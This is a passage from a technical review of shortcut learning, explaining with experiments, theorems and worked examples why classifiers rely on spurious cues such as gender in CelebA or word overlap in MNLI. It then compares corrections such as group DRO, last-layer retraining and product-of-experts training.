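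This could be because the white square always indicated the right class, whereas 2.5% to 10% of the training examples contradicted the cue in the datasets where Barsbey and colleagues planted one. They propose that a large learning rate quickly makes a network very confident, so its mistakes on these exceptions produce a very large loss.

For example, a two-class network might rely entirely on the cue when 2.5% of the training examples are exceptions, meaning that the cue points to the wrong label. The loss on each example is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. If the network is 73% confident in its answers, the exceptions contribute about 10% of the total loss. At 99.3% confidence they contribute about 95%, and training then mostly pushes the network to get the exceptions right. If the data contain no exceptions, training doesn't push the network away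 from the cue.

Barsbey and colleagues also found that accuracy on data without the correlation was higher when the exceptions had made up a larger share of the loss at some point in training. That fits their explanation, but a higher learning rate could affect both independently. A direct test would be to move the square to the wrong position in a few per cent of Suhail and Sethi's pictures and see whether the effect of the learning rate reverses.

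### A clock that made no difference

Networks don't always use an available cue. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, trained classifiers to recognise applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids in sound recordings. For each target, they chose a companion sound, such as laughter for applause. They trained one classifier on target clips that all contained the companion and another on target clips that never did. Clips of the other four classes never contained it, so the companion was a perfect cue for the first classifier.

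The table shows how much the recall score changed when the companion was missing from the test clips. The score is the average of the classifier's accuracy on target clips and its accuracy on other clips.

| Target and companion | Trained with companion | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | −0.075 | +0.098 |
| Dog, clock | +0.006 | +0.035 |
| Bird, wind | −0.176 | −0.083 |
| Car, male speech | −0.130 | −0.006 |
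| Liquid, female speech | −0.268 | 0.000 |

Bolaños and colleagues conclude from the first column that the classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts, since only the change for dogs was not statistically significant (p = 0.433). The effect on the targets is twice as large as these numbers, because only the target clips differed between the two tests. For liquids, the share of target clips the classifier recognised fell by 54 percentage points, or about 27 clips out of 50.

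The second column is a useful check because the clips with and without a companion are different recordings, and one set may be harder. The bird clips without wind seem to be harder, since a classifier whose training clips never combined birds with wind also did worse on them. Nearly half of the drop for birds may therefore not come from a shortcut. The applause clips without laughter were apparently easier, so the first column understates the reliance on laughter. The effect is still smallest for dogs after this correction.

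The study doesn't establish why the clock had no effect. The ease of recognising barking doesn't seem to explain it, because applause was even easier for classifiers trained without companion sounds, and the shortcut was still learned for applause. The ticking may have been too faint or too brief to matter, since the classifier averaged its features over the whole clip. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the clock would then have had high predictivity but low availability. The test could also have missed a small effect, because it had only about 50 clips per class.

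### How planted cues differ from natural ones

A white square planted as a shortcut looks the same in every picture, has nothing to do with the object, and is easy to leave out. Gender in a face photograph is much harder to change on its own because it shows in the jaw, makeup and hair length. In language inference, the words two sentences share are partly relevant to the answer, because repeating part of a true sentence often produces another true sentence.

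The percentages from planted experiments don't apply to natural datasets. In Waterbirds, the background alone gives the right answer for 95% of the training pictures, while in CelebA's blond-hair task, predicting from gender alone is no more accurate than always answering "not blond". Yet Sagawa and colleagues' networks did worse on blond men than on the worst group in Waterbirds.

To imitate a scaffold shortcut in molecules, an experimenter can generate artificial graphs by joining a small motif, such as a ring of five nodes, to a larger frame. The motif determines the label and represents a side group, while the frame usually accompanies that motif and represents the scaffold. Attaching each motif to the other frames at test time would show which part a model relies on. Zhang and Dai (2026) argue in *SCL-GNN* that graph neural networks tend to exploit incidental correlations, although their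 example is a network of researchers in which being a student happens to correlate with studying AI.

The frame of such an artificial graph has no influence on the label, but a real scaffold affects what a molecule does. A model that ignored frames and scaffolds entirely would pass the artificial test and still predict the activity of real compounds badly.

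## Theory: why training picks up shortcuts and why they fail on new data

Some of these experimental results follow from statistics alone, whatever the model. If a cue agrees with the label with probability p in the training data and q where people use the model, a rule that follows the cue has an error rate of 1 − p in training and 1 − q in use. For example, the lexical overlap heuristic is right for 89% of the MNLI training pairs it applies to but only half of the HANS pairs, so its error rate rises from 11% to 50%. BERT's error rate on HANS was about 45%.

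Whether training favours the cue depends on how accurate the core feature is. If a rule based on the core feature is right with probability r, the cue gives fewer training errors whenever p is above r, but is the better choice in use only if q is above r. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) reports an experiment on Coloured MNIST, in which a classifier must tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, each coloured red or green. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that uses shape can't exceed 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. If the two parts are equally large, colour is right 85% of the time in training, and the best rule for that data is to follow colour whenever it disagrees with shape. A network with standard training scored 91.1% on the training data, presumably by memorising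 some exceptions, and 23.7% on the test data.

### The optimal classifier for CelebA

In CelebA, gender alone never justifies the answer "blond", but it changes how much evidence from the hair is enough. By Bayes' rule,

odds of blond given hair and gender = odds of blond given gender × L

The likelihood ratio of the hair, L, is how many times more common its appearance is among blond people than among others. For simplicity, we assume that L doesn't depend on gender. The group counts give odds of being blond of 1 to 3.1 for a woman and 1 to 48 for a man. The classifier with the fewest errors predicts "blond" when L times these odds exceeds 1. L must therefore be above 3.1 for a woman and above 48 for a man, so the evidence must be 15 times as strong for a man.

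For hair with an L of 20, the probability of blond is 86% for a woman and 29% for a man, so the classifier answers "blond" for her and "not blond" for him. Both answers are the best available on data like CelebA. If all four groups were equally large, the probability would be 95% for both, and "not blond" would usually be wrong for the man.

A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that the evidence from the hair amounts to a single score, and that the scores of blond people and of everyone else follow two bell curves of equal width. The only unknown is the distance between the curves. At 2.57 standard deviations, the optimal classifier is right for 41% of blond men, as was the network of Sagawa, Koh and colleagues. The other accuracies then follow:

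| Optimal classifier | Blond women | Blond men | All of CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses hair and gender | 80% | 41% | 94.7% |
| Uses hair only | 73% | 73% | 93.8% |
| Assumes four equal groups | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The 94.7% is very close to the 94.8% that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues measured. The match shows that a failure this large can occur without a defect in the training method, provided that hair is ambiguous often enough, but it doesn't prove that networks weigh evidence in this way.

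*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* disputes that proviso, arguing that hair colour determines the label in CelebA, so the optimal classifier doesn't need gender. This is right for clearly blond hair, where an L of 1,000 would easily outweigh odds of 1 to 48. But two people who labelled the same photographs disagreed about blond hair in a tenth of them, so ambiguous cases are probably common enough for gender to help.

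Still, the statistical account can't be complete, because worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay while the data, and therefore the optimal classifier, stayed the same. The rest of the explanation has to come from why training produces one rule rather than another that also fits the data.

### Simple features first

*Don't blame Dataset Shift!* isolates this choice in an artificial dataset where the core feature predicts the label perfectly. Each input has 300 numbers. One is the core feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1). Another is a cue that agrees with the label in 90% of cases and is ten times as large. The rest are random noise. A linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the inputs, could be right every time by using only the core feature. After training on 1,000 examples, it classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy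 was below 40% on test data where the cue agreed with the label in only 10% of cases.

One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules first and then not go on to find more complex ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. The simplest features need only a single threshold. In their complex features, the two classes alternate in five or seven bands along a line.

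In one experiment, researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each sufficient to predict the label perfectly. They then shuffled a feature's values among the examples to test whether a network used it. Shuffling all 249 complex features did not affect the network's ranking of the examples, but shuffling the simple one made the ranking no better than chance. The same happened with images that joined a handwritten zero or one to a photograph of a car or truck. Four well-known image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicle photographs alone.

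The bias can even reduce accuracy on data like the training data. When the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and the seven-band features were always right, the networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. The same networks reached 100% when Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from the data.

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer and inputs that contain a simple feature, a three-band feature and noise. After a few training steps, the weights on the simple feature are larger than those on the three-band feature by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because features are easier to define in them, and it rigorously defines the bias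 for networks with one hidden layer. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a different simplified model, that the spurious feature is learned faster early in training.

These results apply to real data only if the spurious cue is simpler than the core feature. This is plausible for word overlap, which is much easier to compute than the relation between two sentences' meanings. It is doubtful for CelebA, where the spurious cue is gender and the core feature is blond hair. Colour was the easiest cue to learn in Scimeca and colleagues' experiments with planted cues, and gender is probably harder to recognise than blond hair.

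### Gradient starvation

A model that has learned one feature may stop learning others because its errors have become too small to drive further changes. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described it for features that differ in how often they occur.

The effect follows from the logistic loss, the usual loss for two classes. Let m be an example's margin, the model's output multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), so that m is positive when the answer is right. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its slope has size 1/(1 + e^m). In each training step, an example changes the weights in proportion to this slope, which is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at 2, and 0.018 at 4. If a cue agrees with every label and already gives each example a margin of 4, the training signal for the core feature is only about 1/28 as strong as it was at the start.

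Exceptions keep some of the push alive. Suppose that a share e of the examples contradict the cue and that the model has so far learned only the cue. The two kinds of example pull the weight on the cue in opposite directions, and the pulls balance when

(1 − e) / (1 + e^m) = e / (1 + e^(−m)), or m = ln((1 − e)/e)

At that point, the total push towards a core feature that is right for every example is 2e(1 − e), compared with 0.5 at the start. With 5% exceptions it is 0.095, about a fifth of its starting value, and with 0.1% exceptions it is 0.002, or 1/250 of its starting value. The model still learns the core feature eventually, but training may end long before then.

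*Gradient Starvation* formally defines feature i as starving feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained model's response to j. The paper proves that, under the logistic loss with weight decay, a stronger feature starves a weaker one when learning one of them affects the other. The proof applies to a very wide network whose weights hardly change during training, so that its output is almost a linear function of the weights.

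The effect can be sensitive to small changes in the data. In one experiment, researchers trained an ordinary small network with 500 hidden units on two interlocking crescents of points. When the crescents overlapped slightly from left to right, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a small shift allowed a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Training for longer, adding dropout or weight decay, or changing the optimiser made no difference.

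The best evidence that starvation matters for shortcuts comes from an experiment on Coloured MNIST. It compared a standard network with one trained with a penalty on large outputs, which keeps margins from growing so far that the push to keep learning disappears. Shown blank pictures with only a colour, both networks followed the colour and scored 9.4%, so the penalised network had learned it too. But the standard network was completely confident in these answers, and the penalised network was not. With the digits visible, the standard network scored 23.9% and the penalised network 67.2%. The penalised network had apparently gone on to learn the shapes, which then outweighed the colour. The strength of the penalty was chosen using the test data, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for how much the penalty would help in practice.

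### Two kinds of skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, looked for the simplest conditions under which models still fail on new data. They studied tasks where a simple core feature predicts the label perfectly and a two-valued cue predicts it imperfectly. In the easiest such task, an input consists of two numbers, a core feature equal to the label and a cue equal to the label with probability p.

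Given enough time, gradient descent on this task approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. If the two weights are w_core and w_cue, the ordinary examples require w_core + w_cue ≥ 1, and the exceptions require w_core − w_cue ≥ 1. The smallest weights that meet both conditions are w_core = 1 and w_cue = 0, so this classifier ignores the cue even if exceptions are very rare.

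Yet a classifier trained for a realistic number of steps does use the cue. The first step changes the core weight in proportion to 1 and the cue weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.9 if p is 95%. Later steps correct this slowly because the gradients have shrunk by then. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the cue's share of the output falls only in proportion to 1/ln t after t steps, and more slowly the larger p is. Halving the share reached after 1,000 steps would therefore take about a million steps. They call this lasting effect of the cue a statistical skew.

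To test the effect of statistical skew in neural networks, researchers made two copies of each training picture, one with a cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing pictures until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates leave the max-margin classifier unchanged because they add no new constraints, but the networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the cue. This is convincing evidence for the statistical skew, since the experiment changed only how often each picture occurred.

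The second kind, a geometric skew, affects even the max-margin classifier. On real images, a classifier needs larger weights to classify more examples correctly, probably because a larger sample contains more difficult cases. It can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the cue for the many ordinary examples and the core feature mainly for the few exceptions. Let ρ be the size of the weights needed to classify the exceptions by the core feature, divided by the size needed for the whole dataset. According to the theorem, the weight on the cue lies between 1 − 2√ρ and 1/ρ − 1. If ρ is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue lowers an example's margin by twice the cue's weight, so a margin of 1 would fall to −0.2 or below and the predicted class would change. If ρ is 0.8, the weight is at most 0.25. When ρ is above 0.25, the lower bound is negative and no longer guarantees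 that the classifier relies on the cue.

Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a problem that counting labels would not reveal. They tinted most pictures of cats and dogs blue and the rest green, with no correlation between tint and animal. When all the test pictures were green, a network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. They attribute the drop to a correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels, which isn't visible in the pictures.

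### Fitting the cue and memorising the exceptions

A network with enough weights can classify every training example correctly, because it can memorise the incidental details of examples that contradict its general rule. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) proposes that training favours whichever rule leaves fewer examples to memorise.

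Their artificial data illustrate this with 3,000 training examples, in which the cue agrees with the label 90% of the time. The core feature is so noisy that the best rule based on it alone would misclassify about 16% of the examples, so a model would have to memorise roughly 480. The cue is almost free of noise, so a model that uses it has to memorise only the 300 exceptions. Large models relied on the cue, and their worst-group error levelled off at about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When the cue agreed with the label only half the time, using it would have meant memorising 1,500 examples, and larger models did better on the worst group, as expected.

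Sagawa and colleagues trained ten-layer networks of different widths on CelebA, using a loss reweighted so that all four groups count equally. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Wider ones, which made no errors in training, had a worst-group error above 60%, although their average error was lower.

Without the reweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size, so these results don't mean that size causes the shortcut. Extra parameters cancel the benefit of the reweighting because, once a model can fit every training example, gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier, which is the same however much each group counts in the loss.

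The linear example from *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* also shows that a model with fewer weights than training examples can still rely on a shortcut. Because the cue is ten times as large as the core feature, it needs only a tenth of the weight for the same effect. The model can then fit the exceptions using the 298 noise inputs. Weights tuned to the noise in those examples raise their margins in proportion to the number of noise inputs, but change the margins of other examples only in proportion to the square root of that number. The paper proves that the max-margin classifier depends more on the cue than on the core feature if exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, the cue is large enough and there are enough noise inputs. Because the noise differs in new data, accuracy on new exceptions is at most 50%.

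Sagawa and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a linear model with a very large number of noise inputs. The model's worst-group error is at least 2/3, while a model without the noise inputs can stay below 1/4. The theorem requires that at most one example in 2,001 contradicts the cue. CelebA exceeds that limit, since blond men make up one in 117 of its training photographs. The theorem therefore shows that the mechanism is possible but doesn't predict the error on CelebA.

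### A cue that suppresses a harder rule

Unlike a linear model, which has fixed features, a neural network learns its own. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove that a shortcut can interfere with that learning. Each input has d values of +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither value predicts the label by itself. The third value is the cue, which equals the label except in a share λ of the examples, and the rest are noise.

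They train both layers of a two-layer network on the logistic loss, with a fresh batch of examples at every step. Training goes through three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, the sign of each hidden unit's weight on the cue comes to match the sign of its output weight, so that every unit pushes the answer in the direction of the cue.
2. The weights on the cue then grow exponentially. The weights on the XOR signal can grow at a similar rate, but the cue has a head start by a factor of about √d, because the network can use it before it has combined any inputs.
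3. For most of the training, the ordinary examples have large margins and the gradients shrink. The cue's weights grow more slowly but don't decline, while learning of the XOR rule almost stops.

As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% on examples where it is wrong. This happens even with about as many training examples as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR without the cue. The third phase is another case of gradient starvation, this time in a network that learns its own features.

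The theorem requires small initial weights, large batches, and a share of exceptions that shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log d. The last condition is restrictive because most datasets contain a fixed share of exceptions. In simulations with a larger fixed share, the network eventually learned XOR but never completely unlearned the cue. Some hidden units then carried the XOR rule and others carried the cue. This matters for methods that retrain only the last layer, because they can succeed only if the network has learned the core feature.

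LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse an idealised network with one hidden unit for a fixed λ. Once the cue reaches its balance point, the weight on the XOR signal grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ), where 2λ(1 − λ) is the reduced push derived above for gradient starvation. Starting from a weight of 0.01, the signal takes about five times as long to overtake the cue with 1% exceptions as with 10%, and about 32 times as long with 0.1% as with 10%.

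Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, are more optimistic about training in batches. They model each example as a player that pulls the network towards either the shortcut or the core feature. In their model, gradient descent on the whole dataset favours the shortcut, while the randomness of small batches favours the core feature. On Coloured MNIST, they also found that networks trained with smaller batches relied less on colour. This needn't contradict the XOR theorem, which assumes very large batches with little randomness. But their proof assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two features, and the XOR analysis suggests that a strong shortcut can prevent the part for the core feature from forming.

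### Which models the proofs cover

None of these theorems applies directly to the networks that failed on CelebA or HANS.

| Result | Model in the proof | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Skews (Nagarajan and colleagues) | Linear | Perfect core feature, cue with two values |
| Max-margin shortcut (*Don't blame Dataset Shift!*) | Linear | Under 10% exceptions, large cue, many noise inputs |
| Memorisation (Sagawa and colleagues) | Linear | At most 1 exception in 2,001, very many noise inputs |
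| Starvation (*Gradient Starvation*) | Very wide network, treated as linear in its weights | Two features with linked learning |
| Simplicity bias (Shah and colleagues) | One hidden layer, output weights fixed | Hinge loss, a few training steps |
| XOR (LaBonte and Muthukumar) | Two layers, both trained | Share of exceptions shrinks to zero |
| Game theory (Li and colleagues) | Deeper fully connected network | Squared error, separate parts assumed |

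For larger networks, the support comes from experiments, mostly with planted cues. The experiments with duplicated pictures and with a penalty on large outputs are the most informative, because each changes one part of the proposed mechanism. The mechanisms are hard to tell apart in an ordinary dataset. Under each one, having a large share of ordinary examples favours the cue, so a failure on rare groups is consistent with them all. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that there is no single way that classifiers fail, even in the simplest tasks.

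### When a cue is worth using

A cue that remains reliable where people use the model is useful information. In the bell-curve model of CelebA, using gender as well as hair lowers the average error from 6.2% to 5.3%, so someone who cared only about average accuracy on similar photographs would be right to use both. But accuracy on blond men drops from 73% to 41%. This drop occurs even if q equals p, so a stable correlation shows that the cue improves average accuracy, but not that the resulting errors are acceptable.

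Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove that the same conflict arises in linear regression. They measure reliance on the cue by replacing the core feature with one from an unrelated example and checking how far the prediction still follows the original label. With more examples than weights and no penalty on large weights, this reliance averages zero. A penalty usually makes predictions on new in-distribution data more accurate, but it also creates reliance, because the model can spread its weight over the core feature and a cue correlated with it. At the penalty with the lowest in-distribution error, reliance is positive and still increases as the penalty grows. Choosing the penalty that minimizes error on an ordinary held-out test set therefore produces a model that relies partly on the cue.

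*Gradient Starvation* notes that suppressing the learning of weaker features can protect a network from overfitting if the dominant feature is equally predictive in training and in use. The paper illustrates the opposite case with a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network trained on the book could learn to follow the arrows and never learn chess. The paper argues that learning to follow the arrows is harmless in itself, and that the network fails because it doesn't also learn chess.

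Whether a cue is spurious therefore depends on which change in the data one has in mind. Nagarajan and colleagues define a cue as spurious if it is ignored by the classifier whose worst result across a set of possible test conditions is best. If hair is sometimes ambiguous, gender isn't spurious when the set contains only CelebA itself, but it may well be when the set also contains data in which the correlation between gender and hair is reversed.

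Under other definitions, different features count as shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a feature as spurious if it adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides in training, but not in deployment. The cue in the linear example from *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* would not qualify, because the core feature there already determines the label, yet the classifier that relied on the cue failed. Li and colleagues list three competing definitions, based on failure under a shift, on causation and on sensitivity to small changes in the input. Under a fourth definition of their own, a task with a core feature has a shortcut whenever the model makes some mistakes. That is too broad for finding out why a model fails, because models also make mistakes for other reasons, such as a lack of similar training data.

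Scaffolds are the hardest case for all of these theories. The theorems assume that the label depends only on the core feature and that the cue is merely correlated with the label, but a molecule's rings are partly relevant to its activity. How well the rings predict activity can change when chemists move to different side chains or a different protein.

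## What happens when the correlation is removed or corrected for

Correcting for a correlation can show whether a cue causes a model's errors, but the strength of this evidence depends on what else the correction changed. Adding new training examples weakens the correlation but also gives the model new information, whereas giving existing examples more weight adds no new information.

### Training on sentences like those in HANS

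McCoy and colleagues retrained their four networks on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs, about 8% of the size of the original training set. They generated the pairs from the same thirty templates as HANS but left out every pair that appears in HANS. Half of the new pairs are exceptions to the lexical overlap heuristic. Judging by their counts for MNLI, the heuristic gives the correct label for 89% of the pairs it applies to before the addition and about 53% afterwards.

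BERT and ESIM then got almost every HANS pair right, and SPINN scored at least 90% on each part. DA still got only 26% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right, as expected of a network that ignores word order. Accuracy on MNLI rose by 0.3 percentage points for BERT and ESIM but fell by 3.1 for SPINN and 6.4 for DA. At least for BERT and ESIM, the original failure must therefore have come from the training data.

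A network could also pass this test by memorising the thirty templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments, each time leaving six of the templates out of the added data and testing on those six. The table shows some of the results for BERT.

| Withheld sentence type | Correct label | MNLI only | With added pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Not entailed | 0% | 100% |
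| "Probably the artists saw the authors" | Not entailed | 8% | 84% |
| Clause after "if" or "unless" | Not entailed | 50% | 100% |
| Clause after "because" | Entailed | 100% | 3% |
| Passive, roles reversed | Not entailed | 0% | 0% |
| Passive, correctly restated | Entailed | 100% | 0% |

Average accuracy across the withheld templates rose from 12% to 56% on non-entailed pairs and fell from 98% to 73% on entailed pairs. BERT had learned something general about when shared words do not indicate entailment, but it had also become too likely to label entailed hypotheses as non-entailed.

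A correction can create a new shortcut, as the results on passive sentences show. In one experiment, every passive premise in the added data was paired with a correct restatement, and BERT accepted every restatement with reversed roles in the test. In another, every passive premise was paired with a restatement that reversed the roles, and BERT rejected every correct restatement. BERT had apparently learned to classify passives by their form, because the form perfectly predicted the label in the added data.

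The benefit also depended on sentence length. On comparisons about cats and dogs borrowed from other researchers, the added data raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect this is because most HANS sentences are short.

### Group DRO

Changing the weight of existing examples gives a cleaner test. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst instead of the average loss. If θ stands for the network's weights and L(g, θ) for the mean loss in group g, the objective is

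min over θ of [ max over g of L(g, θ) ]

Working out every group's loss before each training step would be slow. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight q(g) for each group, with all the weights adding up to 1, and repeat four operations:

1. Pick a group g at random, and pick an example from it.
2. Multiply q(g) by exp(η × loss), where η is a small constant and the loss is that of the chosen example.
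3. Rescale all the group weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change θ to reduce the example's loss, with a step proportional to q(g).

For example, suppose four groups start with equal weights, η is 0.01, and the loss stays at 2 for blond men and 0.1 for everyone else. After each group has been sampled 100 times, the weight of blond men grows from 25% to 69%. As their loss falls, their weight stops growing relative to the others.

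Group DRO brings no improvement when applied to a large network with ordinary settings. The network can memorise all its training photographs, which brings every group's loss close to zero. Training on the average loss therefore already nearly minimises the largest group loss, which is the group DRO objective. The network's errors on blond men appear only in new photographs, which neither objective includes.

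Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented the networks from fitting every example, either by penalizing large weights a thousand times more strongly than usual or by stopping training early.

| Worst-group accuracy on CelebA | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 41.1% | About as low |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |

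When a network can't fit all its training data, the objective determines which errors it makes. With the strong penalty, standard training got only 40.4% of the worst group right even among the training photographs, while group DRO got 93.4% right. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average test accuracy by only one to three points. It also raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 21.3% to 84.6% with a strong penalty.

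The two results in each row come from the same kind of network, photographs and form of regularisation. The 1,387 blond men in the training set were therefore enough to learn from, and their scarcity matters mainly because standard training gives them little weight.

But only part of the improvement comes from ignoring gender. Giving blond men more weight also gives blond people in general more weight, which makes a network more likely to answer "blond" for either sex. In the bell-curve model of CelebA, accuracy on blond men rises from 41% to 73% when the classifier stops using gender, and to 90% when it also assumes that blond and non-blond hair are equally common. By this rough estimate, ignoring gender accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement.

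### Giving every group equal weight

A simpler correction draws training examples equally often from each group. In CelebA, each blond man then appears about 52 times as often as each woman who isn't blond. On CelebA and Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues found that this worked much better than standard training and only slightly worse than group DRO. Any reasonable reweighting therefore gives most of the benefit on these datasets.

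On MNLI, the same balancing lowered both average and worst-group accuracy compared with standard training, whereas group DRO with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%. Equal weights don't guarantee equal losses, because some groups are harder to fit than others. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that balancing overemphasized a rare group at the expense of the rest. It is easy to read too much into a correction that fails. If they had tried only balancing, they might have concluded that the link between negation and contradiction had little to do with the errors.

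Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex, so that every local minimum is a global one, some fixed weighting of the training examples does as well as group DRO. For non-convex losses, they give a counterexample with two training examples. One setting of the model has a loss of 0.6 on both. However the two examples are weighted, some other setting has a lower weighted average loss, because it fits one example very well and has a loss of 1.0 on the other. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so weights that match group DRO may not exist, though the practical results on images suggest that this often matters little.

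Models also overfit more on small groups. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. In CelebA, this term is about seven times as large for blond men as for women who aren't blond. Adding it improved worst-group accuracy by 5.9 points on Waterbirds but only 1.1 on CelebA, where the strong penalty had already made overfitting fairly similar across groups.

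### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. In deep feature reweighting (DFR), as Delzer and Bender describe it, researchers train a network normally, then freeze everything except the last layer and retrain that layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size. In the original experiments, a balanced set a quarter of the size of the training set gave results similar to those of group DRO.

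If retraining the last layer repairs a failure, the frozen layers must already have contained the information needed to answer correctly. The network had learned the core feature, but its last layer gave that feature too little weight. This makes it unlikely that the shortcut had stopped the network from learning the core feature at all, which can happen through gradient starvation.

Ravuru and Srivastava found that this account fits one language task but not another. It fits CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which mentions of groups such as religions or ethnicities correlate with toxicity. DFR raised the worst-group accuracy of BERT from 59.0% to 71.8% and that of RoBERTa from 55.7% to 72.1%. Evidently, both networks' representations already contained better evidence of toxicity than their original last layers used. Part of the gain may again come from predicting the rarer label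 more often. Retraining the last layer on data with equal numbers of each label but unequal group sizes would show how much.

On MNLI, the same method lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making it more robust, and it barely changed RoBERTa's results. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to syntactic patterns that are spread across the three labels, so the last layer has nothing simple to reweight when the rest of the network is frozen. Another possibility is that BERT never learned from MNLI to include who did what to whom in the summary of the sentence pair that reaches the last layer. Under either explanation, BERT's failure on HANS seems to arise earlier in the network than its failure on toxic comments.

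### Product of experts

Another approach supplies the cue's prediction during training, so that the main model gains nothing from learning the cue. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first trained a simple model on the cue alone. For MNLI, its input was five measures of how closely the words of the two sentences match. They then trained the main model jointly with this bias-only model and tested the main model alone.

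If b(c) is the probability that the bias-only model gives to label c, and p(c) is that of the main model, the combined prediction is

p̂(c) = p(c) × b(c) / Σ p(k) × b(k)

where the sum runs over all labels k. Training computes the loss from p̂ but changes only the main model. Suppose there are two labels and the bias-only model gives 90% to entailment because every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. If the main model is undecided, the product is also 90%. For an entailed pair the loss is then only 0.11, so the main model has little reason to learn the overlap rule. For an exception the loss is 2.3, and the main model must favour the right label by more than nine to one before the product does.

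Bayes' rule justifies the formula if the cue and the rest of the input are independent given the label. The probability of a label given the whole input is then proportional to its probability given the rest of the input, times its probability given the cue, divided by how common the label is. MNLI's three labels are about equally common, so the last factor can be ignored. Since b accounts for the cue, the main model should end up estimating the label from the rest of the input.

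The assumption of independence can fail. Clark and colleagues tested this by adding a code word to the start of each MNLI hypothesis, which usually matched the label, and a second marker that showed when the code was random. The main model learned to subtract the bias-only model's contribution whenever the code was random. On its own, it then gave only 22.5% to the label the code indicated, where an unbiased model would have given 33%. To prevent this, Clark and colleagues let the main model learn an exponent for b(c) on each example, with an exponent of zero turning the bias-only model off. This raised the figure to 34.5%.

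On HANS, the product method raised BERT's overall accuracy from 62.4% to 67.9%, and a simpler method raised it to 69.2%. The simpler method multiplies each example's loss by 1 − b(y), where b(y) is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label y, so examples that the bias-only model gets right contribute little to training. Clark and colleagues found that results varied widely between runs, so the simpler method may not be better.

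Sanh and colleagues used the product of experts without specifying a cue in advance. Their bias-only model was the very small BERT whose confident errors they had examined, because they expected a weak network to learn mostly shortcuts. They also tried adding the ordinary loss to the product's loss. The table includes their breakdown of the earlier result by Clark and colleagues.

| BERT trained on MNLI | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | HANS, overall |
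|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 62.4% |
| Product with overlap measures | 83.0% | 64.7% | 71.2% | 67.9% |
| Product with small BERT | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 68.8% |
| Product with small BERT, plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 67.9% |

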